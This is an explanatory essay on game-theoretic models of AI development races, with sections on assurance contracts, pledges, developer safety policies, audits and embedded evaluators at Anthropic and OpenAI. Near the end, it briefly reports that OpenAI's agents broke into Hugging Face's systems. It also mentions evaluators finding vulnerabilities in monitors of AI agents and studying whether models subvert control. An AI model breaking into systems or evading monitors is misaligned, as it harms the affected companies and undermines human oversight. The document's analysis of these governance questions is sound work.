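When the race is short, the prize outweighs everything else and the model becomes simple. Count half the prize, spread over *W* rounds, as 1. The average payoffs per round for two teams are then:

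- Two careful teams get 1 each.
- Two careless teams finish *s* times as fast, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*ᵣ, so each gets *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ).
- A careless team that meets a careful one takes the whole prize and gets 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ). The careful team gets roughly nothing.

Mutual care is better than mutual carelessness when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. But care spreads by imitation only if it does better than carelessness against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. That requires 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*). Between the two limits is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where all the teams would do better with care and yet carelessness takes over:

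1 − 1/*s* < *p*ᵣ < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If skipping safety work makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the zone runs from a 33% to a 78% risk of a setback, and if it makes the team twice as fast, from 50% to 83%. With five teams and 1.5 times the speed, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless team that wins.

Premise 2 treats free-riding and mistrust as one problem, and both occur in this zone. A team does better by cheating on a careful rival than by also being careful when 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) > 1. At a speed of 1.5, this makes the race a prisoner's dilemma for risks between 33% and 67%. From 67% to 78% it is an assurance game in which a team must be more than 50% confident that its rival is careful before being careful itself is the better choice. At a 70% risk, it needs to be 82% confident. At a 90% risk, which is outside the zone, 18% is enough.

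The formula omits the chance of exposure because losing a few rounds' earnings hardly matters next to the prize. The chance of exposure matters much more in a long race, where the regular earnings outweigh the prize. Han and colleagues also find that a long race can produce too much caution. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and no chance of exposure, teams earn more if they are all careless at any risk below 50%, but teams that start carefully and then copy their rivals can displace careless ones once the risk passes 25%.

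Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the contestants' average payoff, so they judge whether caution is excessive only by its effect on the teams. In their main model, a setback hurts only the careless team. In another version, careful rivals lose out too, but the limits stay the same for a short race because a careful team that was already losing had little left to lose. A worldwide disaster would also harm people outside the race, so society would want care at a much lower risk than the teams would, and the real dilemma zone would be wider than the formula gives.

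### When rivals can slow down and watch

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible, and a bigger gap can make it more likely. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

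If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither firm would gain by changing course alone. If the danger is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves to match safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do, much as in an assurance game. If the danger is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour pacing.

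Firms may accept more danger than the public would. In the simplest version of the model, where the yearly risk is the same however far AI gets ahead, two evenly matched firms do better by pacing together than by racing together only if that risk exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). If racing together would raise profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the firms would prefer to race unless the chance of disaster were above about 5% a year. Most people would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered the harm to society as well as their own profits.

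They also consider firms that keep their newest systems secret for a time. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheat can build before its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain. This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found, because here a rival's capability is evidence of whether it has kept its promise. A firm that promised to go slowly but suddenly has a much better AI has probably cheated.

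Developers have reasons besides fear of rivals to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the incentive into three parts: the contest for first place, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the discounting of future gains. A developer that fully trusted its rivals might still hurry because it wanted its profits sooner.

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues that developers can sustain cooperation if shared safety work is valuable enough, checks are affordable and penalties are credible. In the model, an audit catches a cheat only 80% of the time. But the proof sketch relies on a theorem for games in which every player can see every move, so it does not establish that cooperation would hold when audits miss some cheating.

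### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race. In each round, a safe move advanced a player 1 step and an unsafe move 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the risk that a player who won or tied would then suffer a setback. For a player who made only unsafe moves, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

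The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a further analysis of 338 players, the most reliable predictor of a player's move was the opponent's last move. An unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80%. Players who were behind also tended to play less safely, but the evidence for this was weaker.

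This looks more like mistrust than free-riding, since a committed free-rider would cheat whatever the opponent did. But players may also have copied unsafe moves out of revenge, or just to keep up. The experiment could not measure free-riding on a rival's safety, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. The researchers also looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the results are weak evidence unless a repeat of the experiment confirms them.

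Using AI systems as players would be cheaper, but they may not behave like people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading language models played the same race and followed more extreme policies than the human players.

Experiments and models of this kind can't show which game real developers are playing, because the payoffs are chosen in advance. Researchers have to assume how much a developer would gain by cheating while its rival was careful, and nobody has measured that for a frontier developer. The gain would depend on how long a lead lasts, how much of the market the winner takes and how likely a disaster is, and developers disagree about all three. The models also treat each company as a single player. In a real company, investors may want to race while the safety staff want to wait, so a developer's motive for cheating could change from free-riding to mistrust when its chief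 executive changes.

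## Promises that bind only if rivals join

A mistrustful developer would take care if it were confident that its rivals would too. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, can help. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) gives the example of a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood. If the dike is high enough, each helper gains 900 and each person who stayed at home gains 950. If too few people help, the river floods the town and each helper has wasted effort worth 100.

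People may stay at home because they hope to leave the work to others, or because they fear that too few others will come. The mayor can remove the fear by announcing that work will start only if enough people come to the town hall. Nobody then risks the 100, but each person can still gain 50 by leaving the work to others. If the mayor announces that work will start only if everyone comes, nobody can free-ride, because one absence means the dike isn't built.

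The town may still flood. If walking to the town hall takes any effort, people who expect someone else to be absent will stay home, and their absence makes the expectation come true. The mayor has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which everyone can still end up staying home.

### A bonus for signing

Tabarrok's solution is the *dominant* assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to those who signed if too few others did. Suppose six developers are considering a pact to run three months of safety tests. If the pact takes effect, it costs each signer 3 and is worth 5 to every developer, including any that stayed out. If it fails, each signer gets a bonus of 1. One developer's payoffs are then:

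| Other developers who sign | All six must sign: sign | All six must sign: stay out | Five suffice: sign | Five suffice: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | **5** |

If the promise binds only when all six developers sign, signing is the better choice whatever each believes about the others. So all six sign, and the organiser never pays the bonus.

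If the pact needs only five of the six developers, one that expects the other five to sign gets 5 by staying out and only 2 by signing. Tabarrok shows that a pact can still form, with exactly the required number signing and the rest free-riding. But any of the six could be the free-rider, and each would like to be. If they cannot agree on who it will be, and each signs with the same probability, that probability is about 81% and the pact fails nearly a third of the time.

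Requiring all six developers to join has a different drawback, because any one of them can block the pact, as in the unilateralist's curse. If one developer values a working pact at only 2, it will not pay 3 to join, and the organiser owes the other five a total of 5 in bonuses. If each developer is independently 90% likely to join, all six join only 53% of the time. At least five join 89% of the time, but a pact of five lets the sixth benefit without joining.

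Tabarrok also considers an organiser who does not know how much each person values the good. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the group is large, a profit-seeking organiser would require about half the group to sign, and the contract would succeed only about half the time. An online essay, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. An organiser could study six companies more closely than a crowd of strangers, but a company might still hide how much it values a slower race.

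A developer can also sign the pact and then break it. The townspeople build their dike once, but a developer has to keep testing for as long as the pact lasts. If a signer secretly skips the tests and the pact survives, it saves the 3 and gets 5, the same as a free-rider gets when five signatures suffice. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) claims that contracts of this kind could provide bridges, harbours and canals privately, but concedes that fleets and armies may require different institutions. A safety pact is like an army in that it needs continuing obedience as well as an initial payment.

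### Experiments with refund bonuses

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) tests the bonus in crowdfunding, where a campaign goes ahead only if it reaches a target. If the campaign falls short, everyone gets their money back plus a bonus in proportion to what they offered. In theory, the campaign always succeeds if the total bonus is no larger than the project's net value. In an experiment on a laboratory crowdfunding platform, bonuses substantially raised the success rate when people could support several projects, and the gains exceeded the cost of the bonuses.

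Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, looked for a cheaper design. They compared fixed and proportional bonuses, and paid some of them only to people who contributed early. They reasoned that many people will give if they see others giving, so a campaign mainly needs help at the start. They reported that designs that encouraged early contributions nearly doubled the success rate at very low cost, and paid for themselves even after counting failed campaigns. Limiting the bonus to early contributors worked as well as offering it to everyone.

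These results are good evidence that a bonus helps people who want a project to go ahead but doubt that others will pay. They are weaker evidence about a race, for two reasons. A crowdfunding platform can hold everyone's money until the campaign closes, but it can't hold a developer's restraint in the same way. A developer that stays out of a pact may also take customers from rivals that joined, whereas people who don't give to a campaign take nothing from those who do.

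The result about early contributors is probably the most useful for developers. The first company to sign is the least sure whether the others will join, so an organiser could offer a bonus to the first two or three. The rest could then sign with more confidence.

### Why broad agreements tend to be shallow

The economist Scott Barrett studied environmental treaties, which no world government enforces. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that such agreements tend either to have few members or to improve little on what the members would have done anyway.

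Suppose each of six developers gives up 2.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint makes all six, itself included, better off by 1. If all six restrain themselves, each gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. But if one stops while the other five continue, it gets 5, because it still benefits from their restraint and no longer gives up the 2.5.

Members keep leaving until three remain, each gaining 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. These three stay because if one left, the other two would lose by carrying on, so they would give up too and the leaver would get nothing. The three outsiders get 3 each and do not want to join. In total, the six developers gain 10.5, half of the 21 they could have had. If there were 20 developers, the stable pact would still have only three members.

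All six stay only if the pact is barely worth having. If each member gives up 5.5 by restraining itself, instead of 2.5, any departure makes the pact a net loss for the other five, so nobody leaves, but each member gains only 0.5. Negotiators can also attract members by asking for less, which makes an agreement shallow in the more familiar sense.

A minimum-participation clause is meant to fix this. If the pact lapses unless all six belong to it, a developer that leaves gets nothing instead of 3.5, so it stays. But the other five may not let the pact lapse, because they would get 2.5 each by continuing without the developer that left and nothing by ending the pact. A developer that expects them to continue has no reason to join. The five signers of Tabarrok's failed contract could likewise agree on a new pact among themselves, so a rule that all six must sign works only if everyone believes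 it is final.

### Sanctions only for those who pledged

A different approach is to leave hold-outs unpunished but deny them the benefit of their rivals' restraint. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* adds pledges to a model of a race between two teams, in which a careless team moves faster but may lose its winnings. A pledge to be careful takes effect only if both teams make it. If a team then breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down. Teams that are willing to pledge stop being careful when they face a team that refuses.

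Suppose a careless team works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one but has a 60% risk of a setback. If two careful teams get a payoff of 1 each, two careless teams get 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 each. When a team willing to pledge faces a hold-out, the pledge doesn't bind, so both are careless and get 0.6. The hold-out would get 1.2 if it could outrun a careful team. Two teams that pledge get 1 each, so pledging spreads as teams copy whoever does best. At a 20% risk, two careless teams get 1.2 each, so refusing to pledge spreads instead.

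The simulation results broadly match this arithmetic. At low risk, most teams refuse to pledge, and they race. At intermediate risk, most pledge and punish cheats. At high risk, most are careful even without a pledge.

Pledges do better than blanket sanctions on carelessness in two situations. When the risk is low and punishment is effective and does little harm to the punisher, blanket sanctions make teams more careful than is good for them. When the risk is around 60%, pledges reduce carelessness more than blanket sanctions do at most levels of punishment. At 75% and 90%, teams mostly take care under both systems.

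Pledges still need effective punishment. In the model, punishment can slow a cheat from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing also slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher is then faster than the cheat. But if it slows the punisher by a full unit, the punisher stops and some cheats survive.

Like the earlier version of this race, the model measures outcomes only by the teams' own payoffs, so its case for leaving hold-outs alone when the risk is low does not extend to worldwide disasters.

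Having only two teams also makes the problem easier. A real developer either tests its next system or doesn't, so it can't choose a different level of caution for each rival. If five developers are willing to pledge and a sixth refuses, the five must either let it free-ride or cut corners themselves. The proposal also relies on legal contracts to enforce the pledges, so it is more an argument against detailed regulation than against courts.

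### The conditions in developers' own policies

AI companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies, though Anthropic's original 2023 policy did not make pausing depend on what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

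Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also complained that policymakers were putting competitiveness and growth first, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

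Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, describes a collective action problem much like the one in premise 1. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

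An appendix sets out how Anthropic will respond to its competitors. The main promises concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
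- If it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Neither promise to delay applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. A rival can end the first kind of delay by catching up, and a single secretive competitor can prevent the second from starting. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic made these promises on its own, without a contract with other companies. Its board can change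 them after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and no competitor can enforce them.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the new version in a personal capacity, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter replied that if the commitment had been conditional all along, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy. The commenter has the stronger argument. A right to change a promise later is different from a condition in the promise, because rivals can see in advance what would meet a condition.

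OpenAI's condition works in the opposite direction. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first do four things:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
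- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Google DeepMind, too, wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

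### Do these clauses build trust or spread defection?

A promise to match careful rivals can build trust, because it gives them some reason to expect care in return. But someone has to go first, and if two developers each wait for strong evidence of the other's care, both may keep waiting.

OpenAI went first in 2026, when it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This is some evidence that a developer will hold back without assurance about its rivals. But the pause followed a series of security incidents at OpenAI itself, so it is weak evidence about conditional clauses.

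A promise that lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does is more dangerous. In the earlier example of five developers, one cheat raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 23%. If a careful developer then loosens its own safeguards and its individual risk rises from 1% to 5%, the total rises only to 26%, so the developer might conclude that it has added little to the overall risk. If all four careful developers reason this way, the total reaches 35%.

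OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival would limit the damage, but perhaps only slightly. A developer with a 19% risk is still more protective than one with a 20% risk. If all four other developers relaxed to 19%, the total risk would be 66%, almost the same as if everyone had cheated. A fixed minimum standard that no rival's conduct could lower would prevent this, as would a rule that developers assess the effect of everyone relaxing together instead of only their own contribution.

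Both kinds of clause also depend on what developers can find out about one another. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) proposed shared safety standards and argued that they would stop careful companies from falling behind. It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to decide when stricter safeguards should apply. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The figures OpenAI published came from its own internal code, so nobody outside the company could verify them.

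## Detecting a cheat without public power

Threats to punish cheats depend on detection as much as promises to match careful rivals do. For a threat to work, the chance of detection (*p*) times the penalty (*P*) must exceed the gain from cheating (*G*), as stated in Premise 3. If skipping a three-month test is worth $300 million to a developer and the penalty is $1 billion, the threat works if the chance of detection is above 30%.

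This assumes that nobody punishes a careful developer by mistake. If auditors wrongly accuse careful developers with probability *f*, being careful has an expected cost too, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *P* > *G*. With a 50% chance of detection and a 10% chance of a false alarm, cheating costs an expected $400 million more in penalties than being careful, which is still enough to deter it. If the chance of a false alarm rises to 25%, the difference falls to $250 million, and cheating pays. An auditor who catches more cheats only by accusing developers more readily may therefore not deter any more cheating.

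False alarms also make accusations harder to believe. Suppose auditors with a 50% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate carry out 100 audits, ten of them on cheats. They will make five correct accusations and nine false ones, so other developers would have good reason to hesitate before punishing anyone. If they instead go back to racing at the first accusation, five careful developers who each undergo one audit a year have a 41% chance of a breakdown in the first year. A second, independent audit of everyone accused would cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%. But if it is no more thorough than the first, it would also cut the chance of catching a cheat from 50% to 25%, which is too low to deter cheating in this example.

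In an assurance game, audits can help even if nobody punishes cheating. In the earlier example with six developers, each had to be about 92% confident that each rival would be careful before it would be careful itself. Suppose a developer starts out 80% confident, and every rival then passes an audit with a 10% false-alarm rate. If the audit catches half of all cheats, confidence in each rival rises to 88%, and the developer still cheats. If it catches 80% of them, confidence rises to 95%, and the developer is careful.

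### What an outsider would need to see

The chance of detection depends on what the norm covers and where the inspector can look.

| Norm on | Evidence that a developer keeps it | Visible from outside | Visible to an embedded evaluator | Visible only through chips and data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A full list of training runs, with the computing power, data and safety tests for each | The rough size and power supply of known data centres | Logs, code, saved versions of the model, interviews with staff | Whether the list is complete |
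| Internal use | Which unreleased models the company uses, for what, and under what monitoring | Almost nothing until something goes wrong | Records of what the models did, alerts, staff messages | Whether a lot of computing goes to undeclared work |
| Release | Test results from before the release, and proof that customers get the model that was tested | The release date, published results and the model's behaviour | Unpublished results, and whether the public account matches them | Whether the data centre is running the tested model |

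Release is the easiest of these to check from outside, because anyone with access to a finished model can test it. Internal use is the hardest to check, and training is also difficult. WPXI reported that Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, but an outsider cannot easily confirm that the company is holding it back.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors need deep and secure access to information that companies do not publish. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, auditors check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

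An evaluator inside a company could still miss a secret training run in another building. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find one. Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, while training it. The developer would keep a record of how it trained each model. Inspectors would take the saved copies from a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the recorded training to check that it produces them. They would also track the sale of AI chips, so that a developer could not build up a hidden stock.

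If a secret run uses a tenth of the chips, a random sample of 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one that the run is using. If it uses one chip in a hundred, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for a similar chance. Large runs are therefore easier to catch than small ones, which suits a norm aimed at the most capable models. But sampling can't detect a run on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

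Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with agreements between states. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They warn that nobody has yet built or stress-tested most of the technology. A chipmaker or data centre owner could also demand some of these checks by contract, but a developer could avoid them by buying from a supplier that does not require them.

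### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

The inspector may also have a financial incentive to overlook cheating. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to plans for state-licensed verifiers, because developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A strict verifier could therefore lose customers to a lenient one.

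Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years. The system assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, it also paid auditors more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

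Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies among plants).

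This is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited firm does not control their work and pay. But most of the changes were introduced together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The regulator could also punish plants based on the audits, and without that threat honest audits might have reduced pollution much less.

Paying AI auditors well would not be enough to make them good. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models 50 auditors and 50 AI companies under a government that makes audits compulsory. Good auditing costs an auditor 1 more than useless auditing, and the government cannot tell which it is paying for. The companies can tell, and some are careful only if they face a good auditor.

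A flat fee doesn't encourage auditors to invest in quality, since a useless auditor collects it too. A reward for each cheat caught also fails if good auditing deters cheating. Good auditors then have nobody to catch and earn nothing, so they stop investing in quality. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every auditor except those found to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

Suppose the fee is 3 and half of the cheats that auditors miss are later discovered. A useless auditor whose companies cheat expects to earn 1.5, while a good auditor whose companies are careful earns 3 − 1 = 2. If only a fifth of missed cheats are discovered, the useless auditor expects 2.4, more than the good one. Somebody therefore has to check the auditors. In the model the government does this, but a trade body could pay its members' auditors on the same terms if it could discover what they missed.

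Bova and colleagues find that, when nobody is sure how dangerous the technology is, private auditors balance safety against unnecessary delay better than a government that regulates companies directly. This supports private auditing, but it doesn't support doing without a state, because in their model a government still requires the audits and pays for them.

AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer's safety, so it has more reason to look closely than an auditor whose fee is guaranteed.

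An insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its policy pays up to $10 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the insurer expects to pay only $100 million, a hundredth of the total. It also has no past claims from which to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. Insurance is better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, such as break-ins by AI agents. It could still make a catastrophe less likely if both kinds of harm have the same causes, but making it compulsory would require a state.

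### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But unlike bank supervisors, the evaluators have no regulatory authority and can stay only as long as the company allows.

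METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has since started work at Anthropic on these terms, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

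Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can question them publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and needs the company's approval to publish.

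OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. In November the company named four assessors, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on narrower terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.
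- Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
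- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI concedes that METR had proposed something broader.
- Goodfire will monitor training and help to find faults, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

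A more serious gap for catching cheats is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he also welcomes the assessments as a first step. An evaluator could find many faults in a model without learning whether the company had broken a norm.

Money is less of a problem than it was in Gujarat. METR lives on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. But AI companies still choose their evaluators, whereas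 the plants in the Gujarat trial were assigned theirs at random. A company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it.

Slow publication also helps a cheat. If a pact holds developers to half speed and one secretly works at full speed, it gains two months' worth of full-speed progress over the others during a four-month assessment, before anyone outside has read about it.

### What METR has reported from inside

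METR has gained the freedom to publish unwelcome findings. In its early studies of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, it worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against regarding that work as an audit. In May 2026, METR published its view that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the section relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

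In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gave the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration, which it could tell only because it had seen the private version and other internal data.

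These findings came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, so METR was evidently free to publish some inconvenient conclusions. But most of the evidence behind them is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that METR's work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The work is therefore better evidence of what deep access can reveal than of how the new programme will perform.

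McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but rivals still have to trust METR's judgement. How much trust they need depends on the norm. An evaluator can confirm that a company ran a required test without disclosing how the company trains its models. A pacing agreement, which limits how fast developers improve their AI, is harder to verify this way, because the best evidence of a company's speed may also be what its rivals would most like to copy.

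Even good access may not be enough if evaluators have too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated the break-in and had six days on site. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) used this to criticise OpenAI's programme, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

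An evaluator who relies on a company's own monitoring will miss whatever the monitoring misses. METR staff spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. They later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research and found a number of vulnerabilities there.

This access shows nothing about a developer that refuses to let evaluators in. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's studies of the Qwen models and of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as having had no company involvement. Studies like these can show what a model can do, but not whether its developer skipped a test or is using something more dangerous internally.

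A refusal is some evidence of cheating, but a careful developer might also refuse for fear of leaks. Suppose half of careful developers would refuse, along with 90% of cheats. If the others were 80% confident that a developer was careful before it refused, they should now be 69% confident. In the six-developer example, that is too low for them to stay careful themselves, even though the developer that refused is still probably careful.

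## Punishing a cheat without public power

Detection deters a free-rider only if a penalty follows. Without a state, the simplest penalty is for the careful developers to stop being careful too. The cheat then loses the benefit of their restraint and may end up worse off than if it had kept the norm, provided the race lasts long enough.

### When the threat of retaliation works

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, with a round for each new generation of models. Game theorists use a letter for each payoff:

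- *T*, the temptation, is what a developer gets by cheating while its rival is careful (5 in the earlier example).
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both are careful (4).
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both cheat (2). It is a payoff, not the penalty in premise 3.
- *S*, the sucker's payoff, is what a careful developer gets if its rival cheats (0).

The last factor is patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth now. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats δ as the probability that the interaction continues.

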